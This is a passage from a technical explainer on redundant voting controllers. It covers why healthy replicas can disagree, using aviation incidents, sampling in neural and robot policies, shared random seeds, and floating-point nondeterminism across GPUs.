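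The narrowest workable tolerance depends on how far apart healthy outputs can be, which varies during a journey. Suppose two replicas read the same control 20 milliseconds apart. They get the same value while the control is still, but their readings differ by 0.4 degrees if it is moving at 20 degrees a second. A tolerance that causes no alarms in steady travel may therefore cause a false alarm in a sharp manoeuvre, when losing a computer is most dangerous. The designer can widen the tolerance during fast movements, but more faults will then be missed during those movements.

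Sometimes the outputs of healthy replicas differ by more than the vehicle can safely tolerate. No disagreement threshold works then, and the engineers have to bring the outputs closer together, for instance by synchronising the replicas more tightly.

### Waiting for repeated miscomparisons

A voter can also ignore a miscomparison unless it lasts, as with the Shuttle's rule of two mismatches in a row. Such a rule works less well if one false miscomparison makes another more likely.

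A controller that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a miscomparison without a fault, a voter that acts on every miscomparison raises 72,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.072 false alarms an hour, or about one every 14 hours.

Suppose the voter waits for three miscomparisons in a row. If the cycles are independent, the chance of three together is 10⁻¹⁸, and a false alarm would occur about once in 1.6 billion years. But healthy replicas that disagree in one cycle often disagree in the next one too, because a timing difference or a slightly different stored value does not vanish in 50 milliseconds. If each miscomparison is followed by another half the time, a quarter of them lead to three in a row. The false alarm rate is then 0.072 × ½ × ½ = 0.018 an hour, or one about every 56 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run for an hour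 a day would have 18 false alarms a day.

The rule delays the response to a real fault. Three cycles take 150 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 metres a second travels 4.5 metres. When miscomparisons cluster, each extra cycle of waiting only halves the number of false alarms, so getting below one in 10,000 hours would take 11 miscomparisons in a row, or 550 milliseconds. After losing a single master computer, the Shuttle would have started to go out of control sooner than that. A system with a voter can wait that long because the voter masks the wrong output in the meantime, but a pair of computers has no majority to mask it.

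A replica with an intermittent fault can also stay in service. If it is wrong every second cycle, it never produces three miscomparisons in a row. One remedy is to keep a score that rises by two for each miscomparison and falls by one for each match, and to remove the replica when the score reaches a fixed limit.

### Removing a replica and letting it return

Many faults are temporary, so a computer that the voter removes may be usable a moment later. Sklaroff calculated how much more often the Shuttle's whole redundant set would fail if such computers were never restored than if they were restored continually. It would fail 16 times as often if temporary faults were twice as common as permanent ones, and 60 times as often if they were four times as common. Restoring computers only in quiet periods in orbit would reduce these factors to 1.6 and 2.8.

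A replica can work normally after a false alarm, as it can after a temporary fault, so designers who expect many false alarms have even more reason to let removed replicas return. But a returning replica must first get the current state from the others, or it will immediately disagree with them again. If the cause of the disagreement remains, the voter may repeatedly remove the same healthy replica.

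Leaving a faulty computer in service can be worse than removing a good one. When only two of the Shuttle's computers were still running, the voting actuators could not outvote either one, and contradictory commands led to a standoff. Sklaroff found that leaving the faulty computer in service would make the computer set fail 5.5 times as often as arbitrarily shutting down one of the two.

### When correct programs take different branches

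Tolerances work if small differences inside healthy computers lead to small differences in their outputs. A program that makes decisions may not meet this condition. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) studied systems in which a voter compares several programs written separately for the same task. It showed that when the programs base decisions on limited-precision calculations, nothing can guarantee that they all decide the same way.

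Suppose two programs must level an aircraft off at 1,000 metres. One calculates an altitude of 999.998 metres and keeps the nose 8 degrees up. The other calculates 1,000.002 metres and lowers it to 1 degree. Both programs are correct and their altitudes differ by only four millimetres, but the voter receives commands 7 degrees apart. A tolerance wide enough to accept both commands would also accept most serious faults. If a third program were added, its altitude would also fall on one side of the 1,000-metre threshold, and the voter would mark the correct program on the other side as faulty.

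Rounding the altitudes first only changes where the two programs can disagree. If both round to the nearest metre, 999.499 becomes 999 and 999.501 becomes 1,000. Treating any altitude within a metre of the threshold as equal to it also fails, because the edge of that band is itself a threshold.

Greater precision makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. If the altitude is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 1,000 metres, and the two calculations differ by one centimetre, they fall on opposite sides of the threshold in one comparison out of 100,000. At 20 comparisons a second, this happens about 0.7 times an hour. Waiting for three miscomparisons in a row may not help either, because an aircraft climbing at 5 centimetres a second takes 200 milliseconds, or four cycles, to cross that centimetre.

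A more effective remedy is for the computers to agree on the value before any of them compares it with the threshold, as the Shuttle's primary computers did with the time. Identical programs can do this because they reach the same comparison at the same point. Separately written programs may make their decisions in a different order or from different quantities, so they may have no common value to agree on.

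Alternatively, each program can warn the voter when a value is too close to the threshold for a reliable decision. If the warning margin is larger than any difference expected between healthy programs' values, two healthy programs will both give the warning whenever their values fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The voter then removes neither program, although it still has to choose one of the two commands. If the programs store their decisions and use them in later ones, they may keep disagreeing long after the altitude has moved away from the threshold.

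The same difficulty arises with identical copies of a neural network if their arithmetic differs slightly. A network that scores "stay in lane" at 0.501 and "change lane" at 0.499 on one computer may produce the reverse scores on another. Because the final step selects the highest score, the two copies would then choose different manoeuvres even though their scores differ by only a few thousandths.

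### China Airlines flight 202

On 14 June 2020, a false alarm in this kind of monitoring disabled all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 as it landed at Taipei's Songshan airport. Each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel, and software compared the two channels' rudder orders. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021) reproduces the findings of Taiwan's accident investigators, who identified three conditions that coincided: the two channels were unusually far out of sync, the pilot was moving the rudder pedals, and the software was switching from its control rules for flight to those for the ground. The rudder orders then differed by more than the monitoring threshold, and the first computer shut down.

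Control passed to the second computer and then to the third. Their channels were also far out of sync at that moment, so the same check disabled them. The investigators called the triggering "undue". A workshop examination of the first computer found no hardware fault.

The pilots could still move the control surfaces, but they had lost the ground spoilers, the thrust reversers and the automatic brakes, all of which depended on the primary computers. The runway was wet and there was a tailwind. Both pilots pressed the brake pedals fully, and the aircraft stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway. Aviation Safety Network lists 87 people on board, all unhurt. The investigators warned that in less favourable conditions, such as touching down farther along the runway, the aircraft could have run off the end even with immediate full braking.

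Airbus found no earlier case of all three computers failing at touchdown on an A330 or A340. By April 2020, the aircraft of this family with electrical rudders had made 8.7 million flights. The three false alarms were not independent, because one landing put all three computers through the same change of rules and the same pedal movements. If they had been independent, losing all three computers within about a second would have been extraordinarily unlikely. Handing control to the next computer helps only if that computer is in a different condition from the last. EASA's *AD 2025-0208* (2025), a safety order from the European aviation regulator, gives the same root cause and specifies a newer version of the computer.

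In *A real-world Byzantine failure*, Daniels (2021) interprets the investigators' report as showing that the channels disagreed because they had read different input values, and calls this a case of the Byzantine generals problem. It resembles that problem in that two healthy receivers ended up with different data, but the published findings do not identify any faulty unit that sent the conflicting values. Poor synchronisation while the pedal was moving is enough to explain the difference.

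### The A320 software change

In the JetBlue incident of October 2025, corrupted data may instead have passed the checks. The A320's nose dropped for about four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators based on preliminary US information, reports that this probably happened while control was switching between two of the elevator and aileron computers. Investigators have not established whether the switch caused the drop or was a response to it.

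They sent the computers to the manufacturer, Thales, for examination, according to NTSB Reports. Meanwhile, the regulators acted on Airbus's preliminary assessment. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) still treats the computer's role as only a possible factor, but warns that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The order keeps the November 2025 requirement that airlines replace the affected version, L104, with the earlier L103+ before the next flight, and now also allows later versions without the problem.

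About 6,000 aircraft might have needed the change, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft in the United States, about 550 of which might need new or modified computers. The FAA estimated three hours of work for each.

Corrupted data can get past a comparison in several ways. The channels may all take the value from one source and so agree on the wrong number. The damage may occur after the comparison, or it may affect a value that only one channel calculates. Daniels suspects the last of these in the A320. He thinks version L104 may have added a function that the other channels did not check and that the software did not protect well enough. He presents this as a guess, and the investigators have not confirmed this or any other explanation.

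Software can protect stored data even where no other computer checks it. The landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. When a particle damaged one copy, the program could detect the difference and restore the value from the other two.

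## Why copies that sample their actions disagree without a fault

Replicas that sample their actions can disagree even when none of them is faulty. Two working computers can calculate exactly the same probabilities, and one may still change lane while the other stays, because each samples its own action.

### From scores to an action

A model that chooses from a list first gives each action a score, which can be any number. The program then converts the scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … into probabilities, usually with a formula called softmax:

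*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much differences in score affect the probabilities. Suppose a driving model gives scores of 1.95 to staying in lane, 0.69 to slowing down and 0 to changing lane. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring action approaches 1, so engineers describe a program that always takes that action as running at temperature zero.

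At any other temperature, the program has to draw an action, which it can do by taking a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, the car stays in lane if the number is below 0.7, slows down if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and changes lane if it is higher. Two replicas with separate random number generators will often get numbers in different ranges.

### How often healthy replicas agree

Two replicas that draw independently both stay in lane with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both slow down with probability 0.04, and both change lane with probability 0.01. They therefore agree in 54 percent of decisions, and comparing their actions reveals a mismatch in the other 46 percent. At a temperature of 0.5 they would agree 83 percent of the time, and at 2 only 39 percent.

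If three healthy replicas independently choose among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³ = 0.352. All three differ with probability 6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.084, which leaves a majority voter without a result. With the remaining probability of 0.564, two replicas agree and the voter wrongly marks the third as faulty.

Waiting for repeated miscomparisons doesn't help. Two replicas that agree on 54 percent of draws agree on ten in a row only 0.2 percent of the time (0.54¹⁰). At 20 decisions a second, a rule that requires three miscomparisons in a row would raise a false alarm in less than a second on average.

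Majority voting also changes how the vehicle behaves. With three replicas, the voter outputs "stay in lane" 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single copy, and "change lane" 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent. Engineers who tested only a single copy would therefore have tested a controller that behaves differently from the one that drives the car.

### Robot policies that start from noise

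Robot arms need continuous movements instead of a choice from a list. Many current models that generate these movements are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *Geometry Guided Self-Consistency for Physical AI* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion and flow matching as the dominant ways to generate these commands. Both methods turn random noise into a *chunk*, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it queries the model again.

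In flow matching, the training program takes a recorded movement *x*₀ and an equally long list of random numbers *ε*. It blends them using a number *t* between 0 and 1:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tε*

The network receives the blend, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict *ε* − *x*₀, the direction from the movement to the noise. To generate a new movement, the program starts with pure noise at *t* = 1 and moves against the predicted direction in small steps until *t* reaches 0. Diffusion models remove noise in a similar series of steps.

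The policy in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes ten such steps. Its chunk covers 50 moments with 32 numbers each, so it starts from 1,600 random numbers. The robot carries out only the first five moments and uses only seven of the 32 numbers for each. If the steps are deterministic, the starting noise is the only source of randomness. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, call deterministic sampling the standard choice for diffusion policies, but some samplers add fresh noise at every step.

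Different noise can decide whether a task succeeds. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a robot model on the same scene with different noise, and only some attempts succeeded. Dai and colleagues say that drawing one chunk at a time is standard practice. They repeated a whole simulated evaluation of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 model five times this way, and its success rate averaged 50.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs.

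In *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues measured the spread by generating movements from 64 noise samples in each of 120 situations for two types of robot. They also trained GR00T N1.7 to give similar movements for opposite noise samples, and subtracted the noise's average over time before each run. Together these changes cut the mean squared deviation of the movements by 73 percent on one robot and 55 percent on the other. The researchers warn that the training may remove useful variety when a task has several valid solutions. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) found that taking only two integration steps also narrows the spread. A narrower spread allows a tighter tolerance, but an exact comparison still fails if there is any spread.

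### When two different actions are both good

Human drivers may pass an obstacle on the left in some recordings and on the right in others. Yao and colleagues point out that a network that learns to output a single movement tends to average such solutions. Sampling avoids this because each draw can follow one solution. But a voter that averages the draws reintroduces the problem, as when the two 10-degree swerves cancelled out in the earlier example.

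Taking the median doesn't solve the problem if the voter treats each actuator separately. Suppose replica A steers 10 degrees left without braking, replica B steers 10 degrees right without braking, and replica C keeps straight and brakes fully. Each plan avoids the obstacle. The median steering angle and the median braking force are both zero, so the car drives straight into the obstacle without braking, which no replica proposed.

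A majority vote selects a whole plan but still flags healthy replicas as faulty. If three replicas each go left or right with equal probability, one side always has a majority, but all three agree only a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters of decisions, the voter flags a healthy replica. If the replicas sample again in every cycle, the majority also switches sides half the time, and the car may waver in front of the obstacle.

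For continuous movements, the voter can choose one complete proposal. KeyStone, a method by Dai and colleagues, draws several chunks and groups them into clusters of similar movements. It then picks the largest cluster's medoid, the chunk with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster. With four chunks per decision, KeyStone raised GR00T N1.6's success rate from 50.0 to 63.3 percent and reduced the standard deviation between runs to 2.9 points.

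KeyStone improves the choice of movement but wasn't designed to find faults. In a redundant set, a proposal outside the largest cluster could come from a broken computer or from a healthy one that sampled a path around the other side of the obstacle. KeyStone also worsens the choice when most of the draws are wrong, because it selects from the wrong cluster.

### Taking the most probable action

Replicas that always take the most probable action need no random numbers. They agree if their calculations match, although rounding differences can change which action ranks first when two are almost equally probable. But their behavior is less varied. The car in the example would never slow down or change lane in that situation. A robot arm that has failed to grasp an object might repeat the same failed attempt indefinitely if the scene hasn't changed.

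A flow-based policy has no list of probabilities from which to pick the highest. The nearest equivalent is to start from zeros instead of random noise. Lee and colleagues tried this with π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The model succeeded 95.7 percent of the time when it started from zeros and 93.8 percent when it started from random noise, so removing the randomness did not lower the average success rate in that test.

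Starting from zeros can be riskier when there are two equally good solutions. For example, an ideal flow model might learn to swerve exactly 10 degrees left or right, equally often. If it starts from zeros, the change it predicts at every step is also zero because nothing favours either side, so it outputs a steering angle of zero, straight at the obstacle. A real network would rarely be this balanced, but a very small imbalance could determine which way it steered.

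Engineers can instead give every replica the same fixed noise, chosen by testing. Patil and colleagues searched for noise vectors that worked well throughout a task, and on 46 of 51 tasks they found one that beat fresh random noise. On a real robot picking up a block, the best vector raised the success rate from 80 to 98 percent after a search of 150 attempts. The same search found a vector that succeeded only twice in 50 attempts. In a simulated block-picking task, fixed vectors ranged from about 5 percent to nearly 100 percent success. An untested vector could therefore make every replica fail in the same way while the voter registered agreement.

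### Sharing the random numbers

Replicas can keep sampling and still always choose the same action if they calculate identical probabilities and use the same random numbers in the same way. Each action still has its intended probability. A computer normally generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.

The replicas must stay at the same position in the random number sequence, because a replica that made one extra draw would get different numbers from the others from then on. Calculating each random number from the seed and the current cycle number prevents this, as long as the replicas agree on the cycle. It also lets a replica rejoin without copying the state of another replica's random number generator.

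vLLM, a program that runs language models, can already repeat sampled outputs in this way. *Batch Invariance*, part of its documentation, gives an example with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.7. The user has to switch on batch invariance, which is still in beta, supports only certain processors and may slow the model down.

Without exact arithmetic, the replicas' probabilities may differ slightly. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ is the *total variation distance*:

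*δ* = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

The quantity *δ* is the total probability that must be moved between actions to turn one replica's probabilities into the other's. If one replica gives the three driving actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a second gives them 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, then *δ* = 0.02. The two replicas can choose the same action with probability at most 1 − *δ* while each keeps its own probabilities.

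Using one shared random number between 0 and 1 can do much worse than this. Suppose one replica gives *n* actions equal probability, so each has a range of width 1/*n*. A second replica moves probability *δ*, no larger than 1/*n*, from the first action to the last, which shifts all *n* − 1 boundaries between ranges by *δ*. The replicas disagree whenever the random number falls between a boundary's positions in the two replicas, which has probability (*n* − 1)*δ*. With 100 actions and *δ* = 0.01, they disagree 99 percent of the time.

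A better method gives each action its own random number, which all replicas share. The program turns each number *u*ᵢ into *Gumbel noise*, *g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ), and chooses the action with the largest value of *s*ᵢ + *Tg*ᵢ. This produces exactly the softmax probabilities. In the driving example at *T* = 1, shared numbers of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 give noise of −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are 1.76 for staying in lane, 2.19 for slowing down and 0.37 for changing lane, so the car slows down. Another replica with the same noise would choose differently only if its scores differed enough to close the 0.43 gap between the top two totals.

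Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, proved that two parties using shared Gumbel noise disagree with probability at most

2*δ* / (1 + *δ*).

The proof shows that both parties choose action *j* with probability at least min(*p*ⱼ, *q*ⱼ) / Σᵢ max(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ). Summing over all actions gives a probability of agreement of at least (1 − *δ*)/(1 + *δ*), because the smaller probabilities total 1 − *δ* and the larger ones 1 + *δ*. The actual probability of agreement is often higher than this bound. With only two possible actions, for example, the parties disagree with probability exactly *δ*.

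The table shows the methods applied to the driving example and to 100 equally likely actions, with 0.001 of probability moved from the first action to the last.

| Method | Disagreement, 3 actions (*δ* = 0.02) | Disagreement, 100 actions (*δ* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 47.1% | 99% |
| One shared number | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 2.1% | 0.20% |
| Guaranteed limit for Gumbel noise | 3.9% | 0.20% |
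| Lowest possible | 2.0% | 0.10% |

One shared number does have an advantage if the actions are listed in a meaningful order. In the example with 100 actions, the two replicas always choose neighbouring actions when they disagree. If the actions are steering angles in order, a small tolerance would cover the difference. Disagreements with Gumbel noise are rarer, but the two angles may be far apart.

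The general limit is older than its application to Gumbel noise. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) proved that if the parties share random numbers but don't communicate, no method can guarantee a rate of disagreement below this limit for every pair of distributions. The paper credits Holenstein with a method that achieves the limit, and Broder, Kleinberg and Tardos with close variants.

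A simple case from Daliri and colleagues shows why. Suppose each of three replicas has ruled out a different one of three actions and picks either of the other two with equal probability. The total variation distance between any two replicas is then ½. The three can never all choose the same action, because each action has been ruled out by one of them, so at most one of the three pairs can match at a time. At least one pair must therefore disagree at least two-thirds of the time. Two-thirds is also the value of 2*δ*/(1 + *δ*) when *δ* = ½.

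For healthy copies of one model, *δ* should be much smaller than that, but a controller makes many decisions. Guaranteeing at most one disagreement per million decisions would require *δ* to be about half a millionth. Even one disagreement per million gave a false alarm about every 14 hours in the earlier example.

When the arithmetic isn't exact, copies of a language model that share the same noise agree on most of their output, but not all of it. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had one computer generate text and another recalculate it with the same seed. More than 98 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words) matched. This was enough for their purpose of checking whether companies were running the model they advertised. At that rate, a flight computer that removed a replica after every mismatch would soon run out of replicas.

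Replicas of a flow-based policy can share their starting noise in the same way, with a voter that allows for small differences in the resulting movements. They also need the same integration settings, including the number of steps. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) compared movements generated from the same noise in one step and in ten, and suggested that the two can end up at different but equally valid actions. Two replicas with different step counts might therefore pass an obstacle on opposite sides even if they share their noise.

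### Letting one replica draw and the others check

In *leader–follower replication*, one replica makes every random choice, and the others check each choice before adopting it. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić) describes this as a well-known approach that works for most programs, including those that use random numbers. For a driving model, the leader would draw an action and send it to the followers. Each follower would calculate its own probabilities from the same inputs and accept the action if it was plausible under them.

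Followers can reject any action whose probability they calculate to be below a limit, such as 1 percent. A fault-free leader would sometimes draw such an action and be wrongly flagged as faulty, unless it first excludes all actions below a somewhat higher limit, such as 2 percent. The gap between the limits allows for small differences in the replicas' calculations.

This check misses a leader whose random draw is faulty but whose choices remain plausible. If the leader changed lane every time, each decision would pass because lane changes have a probability of 10 percent. The followers could also keep statistics to catch this fault, since ten decisions in a row would all be lane changes by chance only once in 10 billion times, but the car would have changed lane several times before the evidence was strong enough.

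A shared seed makes the check much stricter because the followers can work out which action the leader should have drawn. Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the claimed action's total, including its Gumbel noise, falls below that of the action the checker would have chosen. A match scores zero, a near-tie that rounding reversed scores slightly above zero, and a clearly wrong choice scores much higher. The followers can therefore tolerate a near-tie without accepting every plausible action. *Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples* (Rowan, Phan and Khisti, 2025) studies a more lenient test, in which one party draws several samples and a match with any of them counts as agreement.

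For flow-based policies, a follower can regenerate the leader's movement from the same starting noise and check that the two movements match within a tolerance, since it can't simply look up the movement's probability. The noise should come from a shared seed, because a faulty leader that could choose its own noise might repeatedly use a vector that makes the robot fail.

Using a leader also adds a delay, since the vehicle can't safely act until at least some followers have received and checked the leader's choice. If the leader stops, a follower must sample the action instead. It can do this quickly because it has already calculated the probabilities for the current cycle, but the followers need a rule for choosing the new leader that a faulty computer can't exploit.

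Cachin and colleagues also describe Sieve, a method that runs every copy and then compares the outputs. If only a few copies differ, Sieve discards their outputs. If too many differ, it abandons the operation. This suits programs whose copies disagree only occasionally. Three independent replicas of the driving model would have no majority in 8.4 percent of decisions, and a moving car can't abandon that many commands. The blockchain project for which the researchers developed Sieve later switched to a leader-based design.

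### Comparing probabilities instead of actions

Replicas can also send the voter their action probabilities before an action is drawn. Two healthy replicas that assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three actions then send the same numbers, even though their independent draws would agree only 54 percent of the time. The voter calculates the total variation distance between each pair of distributions and treats a distance above a set limit as a miscomparison. It can then combine the probabilities and draw one action for the whole set.

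Averaging is much safer at this stage because averaging probabilities, unlike averaging steering angles, never creates an action that every replica has ruled out. If two replicas each give "left" and "right" a probability of ½ and "straight on" a probability of zero, the average also gives "straight on" a probability of zero. A faulty replica can still add a dangerous action to the average, so the voter should remove any set of probabilities that is far from the others before averaging.

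This comparison can reveal faults much sooner than comparing sampled actions would. Suppose a damaged replica assigns a probability of 0.2 to changing lane instead of 0.1, and 0.6 to staying in lane instead of 0.7. The distance is 0.1, which the voter can detect in a single decision. If the voter saw only independently drawn actions, it would typically need dozens of decisions to detect that the replica was changing lane too often.

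However, the replicas have to send more data, because each must send a probability for every possible action. The action is also drawn after the comparison, so a fault in the component that draws it could send the wrong action to the actuators. Several components can each draw from the same voted probabilities with a shared seed, and their choices should then match exactly.

Replicas of a flow-based policy have no short list of probabilities to exchange. They could instead start from the same noise and compare their predicted directions at each integration step. If the voter sends back one agreed direction each time, the replicas can't drift towards different solutions within a chunk. With ten steps per chunk, this would take ten rounds of communication before the robot could move.

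## Why the same model gives different numbers on different computers

Replicas that share random numbers are certain to choose the same action only if they also calculate the same scores. Copies of one model often calculate slightly different scores, because computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can change with the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip is handling.

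### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most of a neural network's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the position of the decimal point. Suppose a correctly working machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

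Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Each output of a network layer may be the sum of thousands of products. A GPU, the graphics chip that runs most large networks, uses a small program called a *kernel* to divide such a sum among its cores and then combine the partial sums. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation, each dividing the sum differently, and usually pick one based on the chip and input size. The kernels' results are all correct to within rounding, but their last digits can differ.

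Storing the results in a shorter format can magnify these differences. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) found that kernels mostly add in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits. Most of the error arises when the kernels round their results to 16 bits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 4 is 4.03125. If one computer gets 4.015624 and another gets 4.015626, the first rounds down to 4 and the second rounds up to 4.03125, so a difference of two millionths grows to about three hundredths.

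### When a rounding difference changes the decision

A rounding difference changes the chosen action only if it is larger than the gap between the two highest scores. In the earlier driving example the gap was 1.26, much larger than a typical rounding difference.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of the gap in three language models and how much it changes between types of GPU. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but the gap was below 0.1 for about 1 percent of choices and below 0.001 for roughly one in 10,000. In BF16, moving the models from one type of GPU to another changed the gap by a median of 0.063.

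For small gaps, the share of choices with a gap below *x* was roughly *ρx*, where *ρ* was between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift of size *d* therefore reverses about ½*ρd* of choices, because only half of the shifts are in the runner-up's direction. With *ρ* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.063, that is about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a controller making 20 decisions a second would choose differently on the two chips about once every 16 seconds.

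Calculating in 32-bit arithmetic reduced the median shift to about 0.00002. By the same formula, the two chips would then disagree about once every 15 hours. Ten times the precision makes disagreements ten times rarer, but only identical numbers would eliminate them. A driving model may have more or fewer near-ties than a language model, so its rate could be quite different.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

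Thinking Machines gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. This setting turns off random sampling, so every answer should have been the same, but the model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Each token depended on the ones before it, so one different choice could change the rest of the text.

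Some kernels use an operation called an *atomic add*, in which a GPU's cores add their results as they finish, in an unpredictable order. This was a common explanation for the differing numbers, but Thinking Machines found that language models typically don't need atomic adds to generate text. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

The company traced the differences to the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. A busy server forms larger batches, and the library may use a different kernel for a different batch size. In one test, the researchers multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose terms ran up to a million. Each calculation gave the same result when repeated, but it lacked batch invariance, meaning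 that the result for a row could change with the batch size.

To fix this, the researchers rewrote the three kinds of operation in the model that add up many numbers. For matrix multiplication, they used one kernel configuration at every batch size. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, needed a different solution because it may have to add across a very long text. Standard software splits the text into as many equal parts as will keep the chip busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. The new kernel always uses parts of 256 tokens, so the same text becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

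The researchers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which generated 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. The time rose from 26 seconds to 55 with the first version of the kernels, and to 42 with a better attention kernel. The researchers had made little effort to optimise the code.

### What must match for identical results

The most favourable case for an onboard controller is a set of replicas with the same chip, software and batch size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, investigated whether an inspector could recompute an AI model's results exactly. On NVIDIA GPUs, repeated runs matched in every bit when five things stayed fixed:

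- the chip model
- the trained weights, including their number format
- the way the model was divided among several chips
- the software versions and kernels
- the batch size

Different cards of the same model also gave matching results, even when they belonged to different cloud companies. The tests used standard software with no special settings for repeatability. Two computers with the same chip could therefore form a self-checking pair that runs a neural network and compares every bit of the results, with little or no loss of speed.

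The exceptions Cankaya found were some models with compressed integer weights, whose kernels used atomic adds. Changing the kernel for one of these models made its results repeatable. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports another exception on NVIDIA's H100, where the default attention software gave different results for the same request even when it ran alone. In one case a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which are neighbouring numbers in BF16, and the model chose a different token. Switching off that software solved the problem. Engineers therefore need to test the exact combination of chip and software they plan to install, and the tests need to include long runs of repeated inputs.

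A software update can change a model's numbers by changing which kernels the library uses. Cankaya saw no difference between versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, on one type of chip. The network's internal values differed by 1 to 5 percent between versions 11.8 and 12.1.

#### A changing batch

A vehicle's controller can avoid most batch effects because it usually processes one set of sensor readings per cycle. The effects may still occur if the controller shares its chip with other programs that use the same model, or if the input grows with the number of nearby vehicles. Padding the input to a fixed size would keep its shape constant. In Cankaya's tests, the result depended on how many other requests were in the batch but not on what they contained.

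A replica that rejoins the set might rebuild its memory by processing its last 1,000 inputs in a single pass, while the other replicas built theirs one input at a time. Thinking Machines explains that ordinary attention kernels can add numbers in a different order in these two cases, so the returning replica might disagree with the others immediately. Copying the stored memory from a healthy replica avoids this.

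#### A different type of chip

Replicas on different types of chip rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even if the batch is fixed. The libraries may choose different kernels, and the circuits that multiply matrices can add numbers in a different order, which software can't change. NVIDIA's A100, for example, adds eight products to the running total in one step. Chips may also approximate functions such as exponentials differently.

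Cooper and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on three NVIDIA chips of different generations, the A100, L40S and H100. At least two of the chips produced different text on 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and the test. Splitting a model across several chips can add to the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that using four GPUs instead of two generally made the probabilities less stable.

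Robot models show the same pattern. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) tested four combinations of robot model and simulator. Repeating a run on the same machine gave identical results, but replacing an RTX A6000 graphics card with an RTX 6000 Ada changed the robot's actions in all four. The difference appeared within the first few steps in three of them and at step 10 in the fourth.

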